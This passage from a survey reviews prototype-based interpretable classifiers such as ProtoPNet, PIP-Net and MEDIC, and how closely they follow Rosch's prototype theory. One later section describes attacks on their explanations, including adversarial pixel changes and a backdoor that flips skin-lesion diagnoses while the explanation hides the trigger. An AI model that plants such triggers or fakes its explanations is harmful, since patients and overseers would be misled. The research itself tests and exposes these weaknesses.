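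These methods store computed points, but others had used one real case per class. Skalak (1997), in *Prototype Selection for Composite Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, drew one training case at random from each class, repeated this 100 times, and kept the set that labelled the training data most accurately. This was significantly more accurate than storing every case on three of 13 data sets, significantly less accurate on four, and not significantly different on six. It did especially badly on the soybean disease data, which has 19 classes, where accuracy fell from 91.0% to 65.8%.

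In *Prototype and Feature Selection by Sampling and Random Mutation Hill Climbing Algorithms* (1994), Skalak had already briefly investigated choosing the cases and the features together. The new element in Natural Learning is therefore its method of finding them, which compares each training case with a neighbour from each class.

Skalak's explanation for the successes also affects how to interpret Fanaee-T's results. If two classes form compact, well-separated clusters, almost any member of each will serve as its prototype. The program may therefore achieve high accuracy with one case per class because the classes are easy to separate, rather than because it found the best example of each.

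The idea of replacing trees with prototypes is older too. *A Prototype Based Symbolic Concept Learning System* (De la Maza, 1991) presented a "cognitively based" program about as accurate as C4, a successor to Quinlan's ID3. *Learning Prototypical Concept Descriptions* (Datta and Kibler, 1995) offered prototypes as an alternative to trees and rules, and reported that its descriptions were more stable when the data were noisy or changing. Unlike Natural Learning, Datta and Kibler's method can give a concept several prototypes.

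### How closely Natural Learning follows Rosch

Fanaee-T also calls the method the closest machine replica of prototype theory. The paper summarises the theory in four principles: a prototype is the most typical member of its category, it has a few core features, those features apply to the other members, and the prototype can change with experience.

Natural Learning chooses the pair of cases that gives the fewest training errors, without measuring how typical they are. The way it proposes pairs may favour atypical cases. One case in each pair is the member of its class that most resembles a case from the other class, and Rosch and Mervis found that such members tend to be less typical. Fanaee-T calls the stored cases "support vectors", the usual name for the training cases that fix the boundary of a support vector machine.

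Rosch's work on everyday categories offers a partial defence of this choice. She reports that members that share many attributes with their own category tend to share few with neighbouring ones. If a data set has this structure, a case that separates the classes well may also be typical. But the iris rule separates two species perfectly even though its Versicolour flower has an unusually short petal, so a program that needs typical cases has to look for them directly. It could use a definition by the psychologist Amos Tversky, which Rosch mentions, in which the most prototypical member is the one with the highest summed similarity to all the others.

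The principle about shared features is closer to the classical view than to Rosch's. In Fanaee-T's example, an object must have a seat and legs to count as a chair, which makes both features necessary conditions. Rosch and Mervis found very few such features. Typical members in their experiments also shared many attributes with the rest of the category, whereas Natural Learning is designed to keep as few features as possible.

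The stored cases also do not change with experience in the ordinary sense. The program may switch to a better pair during training, but it goes through the same cases each time and keeps the pair fixed afterwards.

Skalak describes two earlier programs that kept more of the theory. Jianping Zhang's 1992 program selected stored cases using a measure of typicality based on Rosch's family resemblance. PROTOS, a 1989 program for diagnosing ear disease, gave each stored case a degree of prototypicality. This rose whenever the case successfully matched a new patient, and a teacher could also adjust it. PROTOS therefore had graded typicality and prototypes that changed with experience.

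### Prototypical parts for tables

Karolczak and Stefanowski focus on how to explain predictions to non-specialists. Most explanations for tabular data score every column by how much it influenced the prediction, which leaves the reader to combine dozens of scores. A complete stored case is not much easier to understand, because people have to read a row of 500 values one at a time, whereas they can take in a photograph at a glance.

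They therefore recommend showing a few columns together, each with a limited range of values. For example, a home of at least 250 square metres, within two kilometres of the city centre and built in 2020 or later could represent the concept "luxury property". If a model instead combined an applicant's ID number with the time of day to predict financial risk, a reader could see at once that something was wrong.

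These concepts have the form of classical definitions. A new home of 249 square metres in the city centre is not a luxury property, just as an applicant one dollar below a threshold fails a test in a decision tree. Another example is "financial instability", defined as an income of $15,000 to $25,000 and a debt of more than $5,000. Someone with an income of $10,000 and the same debt falls outside it. Avoiding such results would take more than the ranges alone, and measuring similarity to a typical case could do it.

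Their own network for medical records, MEDIC, combines ranges with similarity. Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in *An interpretable prototype parts-based neural network for medical tabular data*, divide each measurement into ranges whose centres the network learns. During training, a value x can belong partly to several ranges. Its share of a range with centre μ is proportional to

**e^(−(x − μ)² / 2σ²),**

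where σ controls how gradually one range gives way to the next. Suppose a blood-sugar measurement has two ranges, centred on 90 and 150, and σ is 20. A reading of 110 then belongs 82% to the lower range and 18% to the upper one. After training, each value belongs entirely to the range with the nearest centre, so the boundary is at 120 and the reading of 110 is simply "low".

The network then selects groups of these ranges, such as high blood pressure together with old age, and turns each group into a point in its latent space. For each stored prototype, it keeps only the distance to the patient's closest group. A weighted sum of these distances determines the diagnosis. Finally, the program replaces each learned prototype with the closest group from a real patient's record, so that a doctor can read it.

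Ranges may suit doctors, who also speak of high and low readings, but the network learns the boundaries from its data, and they may not match the ones doctors use. The ranges also discard information about similarity. In the example, 121 becomes identical to 300 but falls into a different range from 119.

Karolczak and Stefanowski also defend prototypes with an argument about data, not psychology. Prototypes show combinations of values that actually occur. Scores show which columns matter, and counterfactual explanations show the smallest change that would alter the prediction, but that change may produce an impossible case, such as a ten-year-old with a doctorate. If a new applicant is far from all the prototypes, the program can display a warning that the prediction has little basis. The nearest-prototype rule labels every applicant, however distant the closest prototype is, so a programmer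 would have to add a distance limit to trigger this warning.

Karolczak and Stefanowski warn that showing a real patient's stored record could reveal private information, which is a problem for Natural Learning in medicine. They suggest using artificial prototypes to protect privacy, but a doctor could then no longer look up the patient behind the explanation.

### From human categories to explanations

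The two proposals share an argument that goes from how people categorise to how programs should explain themselves:

1. People categorise things by comparing them with a prototype.
2. Explanations work better when they match how people categorise.
3. A case or part that a classifier stores is a prototype of this kind.
4. Therefore, explanations that show stored cases or parts work better.

Psychology only partly supports the claim about how people categorise. Typicality affects many judgements, and similarity to a prototype explains many of them, but people also use remembered cases, rules and goals. *Theories of Concept Representation*, a chapter in an open textbook, gives the example of dust, papers, two pens, a cup and an orange, which seem unrelated until one learns that they are all on the same desk. It suggests that the best model may depend on the context and on how people use the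 category. Karolczak and Stefanowski credit Rosch with the view that people compare things with a "mental centroid", but Rosch warned that typicality ratings do not show what people store in memory.

The evidence is even weaker for tabular data, the kind Karolczak and Stefanowski have in mind. Reed and Friedman's descriptions of suburban residents were in effect rows of a table, and people classified the descriptions of average residents no more reliably than the control descriptions.

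Experiments on categorisation do not test whether explanations work better when they match how people categorise. Someone who recognises a bird by its overall similarity to other birds may still want to know which change would get a loan approved. Karolczak and Stefanowski themselves recommend combining prototypes with other kinds of explanation. They cite studies in which people preferred examples or found prototypical parts helpful, but acknowledge that the theoretical claims about cognitive benefits "remain largely unproven" in applied, high-stress settings. They call for experiments that measure how well people perform a task, not just how satisfied they are.

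A model that matches human thinking could also reproduce its mistakes. Karolczak and Stefanowski appeal to the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how closely it resembles a typical case. This habit may explain why people expected the more typical grandmother to win a contest in which every entrant had an equal chance. Karolczak and Stefanowski expect a mismatch between the model's prototype and the user's own to make the user think more carefully. But if a model's prototype of a risky borrower is wrong in the same way as a loan officer's, no mismatch will prompt the officer to reconsider.

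The claim with the least support is that a stored case is a prototype in the psychological sense. Natural Learning chooses cases that separate the classes, and MEDIC chooses the patient records closest to points that helped it predict diagnoses. Neither procedure uses people's judgments of which cases are good examples. Skalak noted in 1997 that "prototype" meant an ideal example in cognitive science but any stored reference case in pattern recognition. Skalak suggested that connecting the two meanings would require finding out whether the ideal examples in a field are also the best ones for a classifier to store. For instance, doctors could rate how typical each stored patient is of colon cancer. But they would probably judge by symptoms and medical history, whereas Natural Learning compares the patients on only three genes.

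## Neural networks that compare parts with stored parts

Whole-case prototypes work badly for photographs. Two pictures of the same bird can differ in almost every pixel because the bird has turned its head or sits elsewhere in the frame. A network can compare points in its latent space instead of pixels, but people cannot look at such a point. One early network of this kind needed a decoder, a second network that turns a stored point back into a picture. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that the decoder fails to produce realistic pictures when trained on natural photographs.

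The neural network ProtoPNet stores small parts of images, called prototypical parts. Given a photograph of a bird, it compares the head with stored heads and the wing with stored wings, then adds up the evidence for each species. To explain a decision, it shows parts of the photograph next to the stored parts they resemble.

### From a grid of vectors to a decision

ProtoPNet starts with an ordinary image-recognition network, known as the backbone. The backbone turns a photograph into a grid of seven by seven positions. Each position holds a vector, a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers that describes roughly that region of the picture. A prototype is a vector of the same length. The network then reaches a decision in four steps:

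1. For each prototype, calculate the squared distance, d², to the vector at each of the 49 positions.
2. Turn each squared distance into a similarity.
3. Keep only the highest of the 49 similarities.
4. For each class, multiply every prototype's highest similarity by a weight, and add up the results.

The class with the highest total wins. The formula for the second step is

**similarity = log [(d² + 1) / (d² + ε)],**

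where ε is a small constant that keeps the result finite when the distance is zero.

Suppose a network knows only woodpeckers and sparrows and stores three prototypes. With ε at 0.0001, an invented photograph might give these results:

| Prototype | Smallest d² | Highest similarity | Weight for woodpecker | Weight for sparrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| woodpecker head | 0.01 | 4.6 | 1 | 0 |
| woodpecker wing | 0.1 | 2.4 | 1 | 0 |
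| sparrow head | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0 | 1 |

The woodpecker scores 4.6 + 2.4 = 7.0 and the sparrow scores 1.1. The network converts scores to probabilities by making each class's probability proportional to e^score, which gives the woodpecker 99.7%. The woodpecker has an unfair advantage in this example because it has two prototypes. ProtoPNet gives every class the same number, ten in the experiments. In one of Chen and colleagues' real examples, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker scored 6.5 for similarity to a stored head and 4.4 for similarity to a stored wing.

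A head counts equally wherever it appears in the picture, because the third step keeps only the highest similarity. But the sum does not reflect how the parts fit together, apart from what each vector encodes about its surroundings. Murphy criticized bare lists of features for the same reason.

### Training, projection and the final layer

Training has three stages. In the first, the program adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together to reduce

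**loss = classification error + λ₁ × cluster cost + λ₂ × separation cost.**

The classification error is the cross-entropy, which is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. For the cluster cost, the program finds the smallest squared distance between any of an image's 49 vectors and any prototype of its own class, then averages this over the training images. The separation cost is the negative of the same average, computed with prototypes of other classes. The photograph in the example would contribute 0.01 to the cluster cost and −0.5 to the separation cost. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ are the weights of these two costs.

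The backbone changes too, so patches from woodpeckers gather around woodpecker prototypes in the latent space. During this stage, the weights stay fixed at 1 between a prototype and its own class and at −0.5 between a prototype and every other class.

The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest vector from a training image of its class. Each prototype then corresponds to a region of a real photograph, so the network needs no decoder to display it. The program marks the smallest rectangle containing the 5% of the image that best matches the prototype. Only separate tests can show whether people see in that rectangle what the network responds to.

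Projection could also change some predictions. Chen and colleagues prove that a correct prediction stays the same if the prototypes move only a little and the winning class leads by a large enough margin. With ten prototypes per class, their formula requires a lead of more than 20 × log 2, or about 13.9, so the guarantee does not cover close decisions.

The third stage adjusts only the final layer's weights. A penalty pushes the weights of −0.5 towards zero, because Chen and colleagues want the network to rely less on reasoning such as "this is a woodpecker because it is not a sparrow". Saralajew and colleagues, by contrast, later let the absence of a component count as evidence.

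Chen and colleagues tested ProtoPNet on a standard collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, cropped to the bird. They compared it with the same backbones without prototypes:

| Backbone | Plain network | ProtoPNet |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 74.6% | 76.1% |
| VGG-19 | 75.1% | 78.0% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.3% | 79.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5% | 78.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.5% | 80.2% |
| DenseNet-161 | 82.2% | 80.1% |

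Using prototypes therefore lowered accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points, and it raised accuracy for the two weakest backbones. Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8% but tripled the number of prototypes used in each decision.

### Shorter explanations

Ten prototypes for each of 200 species make 2,000, far more than anyone would read. Later networks reduced this number in different ways. ProtoPShare merges prototypes after training, and ProtoPool lets classes share them from the start. ProtoTree arranges them in a decision tree, so each test in the tree asks whether some part of the image resembles a stored part. Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, in *PIP-Net*, compare these networks with their own on the bird photographs:

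| Network | Prototypes in total | Prototypes used for one prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 2,000 | 2,000 | 79.2% |
| ProtoPShare | 400 | 400 | 74.7% |
| ProtoPool | 202 | 202 | 85.5% |
| ProtoTree | 202 | 8.3 | 82.2% |
| PIP-Net | 495 | 10 | 84.3% |

PIP-Net works like a scoring sheet. It gives each prototype a presence score between 0 and 1, then adds up the scores using weights that are never negative. Training drives more than 99% of the weights to zero, so only about four of the ten prototypes count towards the predicted species.

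If an image contains no relevant part, every class scores close to zero, and PIP-Net can reject the image instead of classifying it. Nauta and colleagues trained a version on cats and dogs and set its thresholds to accept 95% of new pet photographs. It accepted 0.9% of car photographs and 12.9% of bird photographs. PIP-Net cannot count parts, so it would fail to distinguish two classes that differ only in how many times a part occurs.

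PIP-Net also stores no prototype vectors. Each of its "prototypes" is one output of the network, shown to people as the patches of training images that activate it most strongly.

The prototypes shown can also be fewer than those that decided the outcome. In *Beyond L2*, Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026) calculate how many of the strongest similarities a person must know before no other class could win. In the woodpecker example, the 4.6 for the woodpecker's head is not enough, because the sparrow's head could also score 4.6. Once the second-strongest similarity, the 2.4 for the wing, is known, the sparrow can have at most 2.4 and the woodpecker has at least 7.0, so two similarities are enough to show that the woodpecker wins.

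On the bird photographs, ProtoPNet needed 314 similarities on average to guarantee its answer, and PIP-Net needed 18. This standard is strict because it assumes that every unlisted similarity is as high as it could be. Still, a display of ten woodpecker parts is usually far too small to guarantee ProtoPNet's answer. This limits the explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what produced the output.

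### Ambiguous patches

Reducing the number of prototypes can make each one harder to interpret. Nauta and colleagues illustrate this with cartoons in which children are happy if the picture contains a sun or a dog, and sad otherwise. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree encourage images of the same class to have the same prototypes, so they could learn one prototype that matches both suns and dogs. It would predict happiness perfectly, but someone who saw it illustrated with a dog would not guess that it also matches suns.

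PIP-Net therefore trains without class labels before it trains with them. In this first stage, the program makes two altered copies of each image and rewards the network for assigning corresponding patches to the same prototype. Another term in the loss encourages every prototype to appear in each batch of images, because the network could otherwise assign all patches to a single prototype.

Even a patch that always shows the same part can be ambiguous. If a stored patch shows a red wing, a reader cannot tell whether its colour or its shape mattered. The Bayesian Case Model addressed this by listing the important features of each stored case. LucidPPN processes colour separately from shape and texture, so its explanations can show how much each contributed. According to *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026), LucidPPN needs a separate network to find the parts first, and its accuracy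 on the birds is 81.5%, almost three points below PIP-Net's.

Square patches also fit some body parts badly. Ecologists tell male from female mountain gazelles by their horns, which are long and curved in males, and by the build of the neck and body. *Part-Set Prototypes for Explainable Mountain Gazelles Sex Classification* (Boneh Shitrit, Kedem and colleagues, 2026) therefore makes each prototype a set of 4 to 12 vectors that can match regions of any shape.

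The vectors in a set compete for regions, because two horn vectors would otherwise both match whichever horn is clearer. A vector with no good match can drop out, as when a gazelle in profile shows only one horn, but it still counts when the program averages the set's similarities. In a test on 240 photographs from cameras absent from the training data, the network averaged an F-measure of 0.878 over the two sexes. A linear classifier with the same backbone but no prototypes did about equally well.

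### Prototypes that become identical

A class may have ten prototypes that all match the same part of the bird, such as its head. *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces this to neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in the training of many classifiers. Minimising the cross-entropy draws the latent vectors of each class towards their average and pushes the averages of different classes apart. This helps classification, because the differences between two woodpeckers don't help to tell woodpeckers from sparrows. But if all the vectors of a class end up at one point, the best place for each of its prototypes is that point.

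Earlier networks added a penalty for similar prototypes, which the classification error could outweigh. Jia and colleagues' network, AMP, uses a strict constraint instead. The prototypes of a class must be orthonormal, which means that each has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others. No two can then be identical. For a class with prototypes u₁, u₂ and so on, the score is

**σ₁ × highest (u₁·f)² + σ₂ × highest (u₂·f)² + ...,**

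where f is the vector at a grid position, and "highest" means the largest value over all positions. The weights σ are never negative, and training can reduce them to exactly zero, so a class that needs fewer parts keeps fewer prototypes. Most bird photographs activate three.

Suppose the prototypes are (1, 0) and (0, 1), a woodpecker's head gives the vector (0.9, 0.2), and its wing gives (0.3, 0.8). The first prototype matches the head best, with 0.9² = 0.81, and the second matches the wing best, with 0.8² = 0.64. But if every patch had collapsed to (0.7, 0.7), both prototypes would score 0.49 on every patch, so neither would pick out a part. The constraint keeps the prototypes different but cannot restore differences between patches that the backbone has removed, so it can help only if the collapse is incomplete or if training under the constraint prevents some of it.

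Removing the constraint from AMP lowered accuracy on the birds from 88.4% to 85.2%, which suggests that the constraint helps. Removing AMP's penalty for prototypes that respond to the same region lowered accuracy only to 88.1%.

*OPAL* goes further and fixes the prototypes before training begins. Each class has five coordinates of its own, and each coordinate serves as one prototype, so 200 species need 1,000 coordinates. At every grid position, the coordinates share a total activation of 1. The network then takes each coordinate's highest activation across the grid, scales the resulting vector to length 1, and chooses the class whose "anchor" is closest. A class's anchor has equal values on its own coordinates and zero on the others.

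With two coordinates per class, the anchor for woodpeckers would be about (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0). An image with evidence for one part, (1, 0, 0, 0), is 0.77 from the anchor, while an image with evidence for both parts, (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0), is 0.14 from it. The network therefore does better when it finds several parts than when it finds one, and it needs none of the extra loss terms that ProtoPNet uses. But OPAL's prototypes are axes that the researchers assign to each class before training, and they aren't taken from images. During training, the network learns to associate bird parts with these axes.

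*Diverse by Design* (2026) also builds variety into the network's structure and reports 81.57% accuracy on the birds with a DenseNet-161 backbone. In its experiments, shortening the feature vectors from 16 numbers to 8 made the prototypes more diverse but lowered accuracy.

### Adding prototypes to a trained network

ProtoPNet and many of its successors retrain the whole backbone, which takes a lot of computation for large networks. *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) leaves the backbone unchanged and replaces only the part that turns its vectors into class scores. It first builds a "codebook" of prototypes without using class labels. Each patch vector from the training images is assigned to its nearest prototype, and each prototype is moved towards the vectors assigned to it, so it becomes something like the average of a cluster of similar patches. The method then learns non-negative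 weights from prototypes to classes, as in PIP-Net.

With the backbone fixed, each pass through the bird photographs took 11.5 seconds instead of 22.0. ProtoQuant also works on ImageNet's thousand categories. Its accuracy there was 77.9% with a ResNet-50 backbone, compared with 80.9% for the plain network, and 82.9% with ConvNeXt-Large, compared with 84.1%.

However, its explanations can be long. When Janusz and colleagues allowed only ten prototypes per bird species, accuracy fell from 87.8% to 67.2%. Further training then raised it to 86.1%. A backbone trained for another purpose apparently spreads the useful information over many kinds of patch, so short explanations require some retraining after all.

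Other methods explain a trained classifier without changing its predictions. Carretero and colleagues describe two of them. One, by Tan and colleagues, breaks the classifier's final layer into parts. The other, EPIC, rearranges the backbone's outputs so that each corresponds more closely to one visible pattern. These methods lose no accuracy, but they cannot improve a backbone that mixes unrelated patterns.

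*DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) uses no class labels, even to train the backbone. The program learns 1,024 part prototypes and describes each image with at most 16 of them. For each prototype used, it also records how the part in the image differs from the prototype, such as the type of wheel on a car. A small network then tries to reconstruct the backbone's summary of the whole image from this description alone.

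A linear classifier labelled 83.2% of ImageNet photographs correctly using the reconstruction, compared with 83.4% using the original summary, so the description loses very little information. But because the small network combines the parts before classification, the class score is not a simple sum of similarities as it is in ProtoPNet.

### Accuracy in 2026

Several networks from 2026 come close to plain networks on the 200 bird species or do better:

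| Network | Backbone | With prototypes | Plain network in the same paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPAL | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 85.6% | 84.2% |
| ProtoQuant | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 87.6% | 88.4% |
| AMP | ResNet-50 | 88.4% | 85.1% |

These figures do not show which network is best. The plain ConvNeXt-Tiny scored 84.2% in OPAL's paper and 88.4% in ProtoQuant's, and it has no prototypes, so prototypes cannot explain the difference. OPAL beats the first score but not the second. AMP had the advantage of a backbone already trained on iNaturalist, a large collection of wildlife photographs, and it used images cropped to the bird at twice the usual width and height. The best plain network that Jia and colleagues tested under the same conditions reached 89.2%.

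OPAL's comparison with older networks has a similar weakness. It compares ProtoPNet's 79.2% with the plain ConvNeXt-Tiny, but that figure matches the one Chen and colleagues reported for ProtoPNet with the much older ResNet-34 backbone. Jia and colleagues got 84.0% from ProtoPNet with a newer training procedure and the same backbone as AMP. Much of the progress since 2018 therefore comes from better backbones and training, but the results show that networks can use prototypical parts with little or no loss of accuracy.

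### Phrases instead of patches

The same method works for text. A film review may praise the visuals and criticise the plot, so comparing the whole review with a stored one would hide the reasons for a decision. In *ProtoLens* (Wei and Zhu, 2025), each prototype is a vector that the program compares with every short run of words in the review. The program fits bell curves to the similarities along the text, selects the most important curve, and uses its centre and width to extract a phrase. It then measures how similar the phrase is to the prototype. A weighted sum of these similarities across all the prototypes determines whether the review is classified as positive.

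During training, the program regularly moves each prototype towards the average of the three sentences most similar to it in a set of representative sentences. The prototype is therefore close to the sentences a reader sees, whereas a ProtoPNet prototype is exactly the vector of one training patch.

ProtoLens classified 90.3% of film reviews correctly, compared with 87.7% for a simple classifier that weights individual words. On a collection of encyclopaedia entries, the gap was smaller, at 99.5% to 99.3%. Wei and Zhu also report that MPNet, the language model on which ProtoLens builds, scored 84.6% on the film reviews on its own. This was lower than the word-weighting classifier's score, so MPNet was a weak baseline for that task.

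### Distinctive parts and typical members

A prototypical part can be less representative of its category than a prototype in Rosch's sense. Chen and colleagues want each prototype to represent something characteristic of its own class and not of others, and the separation cost penalises any prototype that also matches other species. This requirement corresponds to cue validity. Rosch and Mervis's typical members also share many attributes with the rest of their own category. ProtoPNet requires much less sharing, because the cluster cost counts only the best match between one patch of an image and one of the class's ten prototypes. A prototype can therefore match only a few unusual birds, as long as other prototypes cover the rest.

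Suppose a training set has ten photographs of a species. Eight show a brown wing, which also appears in 30 photographs of other species. Three show a yellow throat, which no other species has. The throat has a cue validity of 3/3 = 1, and the wing has a cue validity of 8/38, or about 0.21. Rosch and Mervis instead weighted an attribute by the number of category members that have it, which gives the wing a weight of 8 and the throat a weight of 3. A typical photograph of the species shows a brown wing and no yellow throat, but storing the throat would help a network trained to separate species.

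A prototypical part is also a fragment, whereas Rosch asked people how good an example of a bird a whole robin is. A part such as a robin's wing is more like one of the attributes that Rosch and Mervis's students listed. The class score resembles a family-resemblance score, since both add up the weights of the attributes an item has. However, Rosch and Mervis weighted each attribute by how many members share it, while the network's weights are set to predict the labels as well as possible. Projection does not make up for this difference, because it takes the closest patch from any bird of the right species, whether or not that bird is typical.

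Some of this research draws on a psychological theory other than prototype theory. Nauta and colleagues cite Irving Biederman's 1987 recognition-by-components theory, which holds that people recognise objects by dividing them into parts. That theory does not depend on prototype theory's claim that some birds, for example, are better examples of their category than others.

The prototypes that ProtoQuant and DisParQ learn without labels are closer to Rosch's account in one respect, because they are learned to represent patches that occur often, not to separate classes. DisParQ also records how each part differs from its reference. This difference could measure typicality if it agreed with people's judgments, but it would rank only parts, such as wheels, and not the cars they belong to.

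## Whether a network's similarity is the similarity people see

ProtoPNet explains a decision by showing a patch of the new photograph beside a stored patch and presenting them as similar. In the network, "similar" means that the patches' vectors are close together in the latent space. A reader will take it to mean that the patches look alike, and will assume that whatever they visibly share, such as a red crown, produced the high score. The explanation is faithful only if both assumptions are true.

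Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, require that a ProtoPNet rate two patches as similar if and only if a human does. They argue that pointing out a similarity explains a decision only when the network and the person rate the two things as similar for the same reasons. Matching ratings do not guarantee this, since a person's rating may depend on a wing's shape and the network's on the wing's colour.

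### Heads on stomachs and compressed photographs

Hoffmann and colleagues first tested whether patches that are close in the latent space must look alike. They took bird photographs in which ProtoPNet had matched a stored head to the bird's head, and searched for changes that would move the match elsewhere, altering each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. In their examples, the stored head then matched the bird's stomach, with a higher similarity than in the original match. The changes were invisible to people, and the network still named the right species.

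They repeated the search on 200 correctly classified photographs, trying to move any of the five strongest matches in each. They succeeded for 99.5% of the photographs with a ResNet-18 backbone and 93.0% with ResNet-34. However, someone has to compute such changes deliberately, and image-recognition networks in general are vulnerable to them. The experiment shows that closeness in the latent space does not guarantee a visible resemblance, but not how often that resemblance is missing in ordinary photographs.

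The second experiment is more worrying because the same thing could happen by accident. Hoffmann and colleagues heavily compressed the photographs of 100 of the 200 species, chosen at random, and trained new networks. With ResNet-18, accuracy was 80.2% on test photographs compressed in the same way, but 44.8% on the originals. The similarities to the stored parts also dropped sharply, though the two versions of each photograph looked almost the same to people. The network had evidently learned to tell species apart by the faint traces that compression leaves, and a display of heads and wings would not have revealed this. A medical data set could contain a similar clue if most scans of one disease came from one machine.

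Both problems have partial remedies. Training on deliberately altered images lowered the success rate of the first attack to 34.0% for ResNet-18 and 27.0% for ResNet-34, but accuracy on normal photographs fell from 75.8% to 56.3% for ResNet-18 and from 79.6% to 58.8% for ResNet-34. The remedy for compression reduced accuracy far less. When Hoffmann and colleagues compressed a random half of the training images regardless of species, ResNet-18 reached 76.3% on the originals and 74.7% on compressed photographs, and the similarities became much steadier. This second remedy works only if the developer already knows which irrelevant clue to remove.

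### A bird classifier with car parts

The stored parts need not even come from birds. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, trained ProtoViT, a later relative of ProtoPNet, to recognise the 200 bird species. They then replaced each stored part with the closest match from a different set of photographs and trained the network a little further. One set contained 13 bird species that were not among the 200, and the other contained only cars:

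| Backbone | Original bird parts | Parts of other bird species | Car parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |

With car parts, the best network lost only 1.5 percentage points. One explanation matched a small seabird's eye to a car headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4.

ProtoViT measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Suppose the wings of species A point at 0° and those of species B at 40°, while two stored car parts point at −30° and 70°. A's wings then have similarities of 0.87 and 0.34 to the car parts, and B's have 0.34 and 0.87. The final layer needs only similarities that differ between species, so it can separate A from B perfectly using these numbers, even though neither species' wings are close to either car part.

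Baniecki and Biecek's result shows that a ProtoViT's high accuracy is no evidence that its prototypes are good. It does not show that an ordinary ProtoViT has misleading prototypes, because Baniecki and Biecek had full access to the network and set out to make its explanations useless. Anyone would notice a car door in an explanation of a bird, but few people would notice a wing from the wrong species, and both kinds of substitution reduced accuracy by a similarly small amount. Baniecki and Biecek also warn of confirmation bias, the tendency to find what one expects. Someone who reads that two patches are similar can usually find some respect in which they are.

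The labels may also not determine which prototypes a network should have. Jia and colleagues note this about AMP, their network with prototypes at right angles to one another. Suppose the prototypes are (1, 0) and (0, 1), both with a weight of 1. A patch with the vector (0.9, 0.2) scores 0.81 + 0.04 = 0.85. If both prototypes turn by 45°, the terms become about 0.605 and 0.245, which still add up to 0.85, but an explanation would now show different parts. Jia and colleagues therefore add terms to the loss that favour prototypes with small, separate regions in the image. Such prototypes are easier to read, but they are shown partly because they are tidy.

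PIP-Net stores no prototype vectors, so it is immune to the substitution of car parts, but Baniecki and Biecek attacked it in another way. They trained PIP-Nets for diagnosing skin lesions so that a small pattern in a corner of the image would reverse the diagnosis but barely change the explanation. With a ConvNeXt-Tiny backbone, the pattern changed 91.0% of the diagnoses, and accuracy on images without the pattern fell only from 87.6% to 87.5%. When the attack succeeded, the explanation did not highlight the pattern. In another version of the attack, the explanation showed misleading evidence for the new diagnosis.

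Their experiments also weaken the earlier evidence that PIP-Net can reject unfamiliar images. Their medical PIP-Nets accepted about 65% of bird photographs as skin lesions or X-rays, a far higher share than Nauta and colleagues found with cats and dogs.

### Where the evidence lies in the picture

ProtoPNet marks the matching region by enlarging its small grid of similarities to the size of the photograph. This relies on the vector at each position depending mainly on the pixels underneath it. But in a deep network the vector can also depend on a wide surrounding area, so the pixels that produced the similarity may lie outside the marked region.

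*Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023) compares these enlarged maps with PRP and SmoothGrad, two methods that estimate how much each pixel contributed to the similarity. The enlarged maps were less faithful than either. A related paper, *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023), deletes the pixels that each method ranks as most important. Deleting the pixels chosen by the enlarged map had almost no effect on the similarity, but when PRP chose the pixels, deleting 0.3% of the image was enough to lower it.

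The enlarged maps can also make a network look worse than it is. Some marked the background, which suggested that the network recognised birds by their surroundings. When PRP was used to locate the prototypes, only one prototype in one of the networks, or 0.5% of the total, was off the bird. A better display therefore solves much of this problem without changing the network.

*Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (2023) proposes changing the training instead. The program processes each image twice, the second time with everything outside the matching region masked. If the similarity changes, pixels outside the region must have influenced it. An extra term in the loss penalises the difference, which pushes the network to rely on the region shown in the explanation.

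Tests that delete or mask pixels produce images unlike any in the training data, so a network may react to the hole rather than to the missing content. Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2025), in *Tell me why*, therefore use FunnyBirds, a collection of artificial birds designed for such tests. The exact locations of every bird's beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings are known, as are the parts that distinguish one class from another.

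PIP-Net's prototypes were highly consistent, meaning that each tended to mark the same body part in different images. But PIP-Net scored zero on a test of whether its explanations reflect the parts that distinguish the classes. ProtoViT did well on many of the faithfulness tests, though its individual prototypes often marked different body parts in different images. How easily people can name a prototype can therefore be a poor guide to how well it reflects the network's decision.

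ProtoFM, Turbé and colleagues' network, does better on the two measures combined. It leaves a large pretrained backbone unchanged and trains only about 1.3 million additional parameters. Its average score on the FunnyBirds tests was 0.92, the highest of any prototype network they tested, but its consistency score of 0.65 was below PIP-Net's. On real bird photographs, it reached 86.3% accuracy, compared with 89.6% for a plain classifier on the same backbone.

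ProtoFM drops projection, the step that replaces each learned prototype with a real patch. Turbé and colleagues argue that a prototype tied to a single patch fits neither psychological theory, since exemplar theory requires many cases and prototype theory requires an abstraction from them. ProtoFM instead shows several patches for each prototype, which they describe as the exemplar approach. But the network still compares an image with one learned vector per prototype, so only its display resembles an exemplar model.

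### How many similarities guarantee a prediction

Turbé and colleagues report that the three or four prototypes shown often account for less than half of the winning class's score. They recommend printing the prototypes' percentage of the score beside every explanation.

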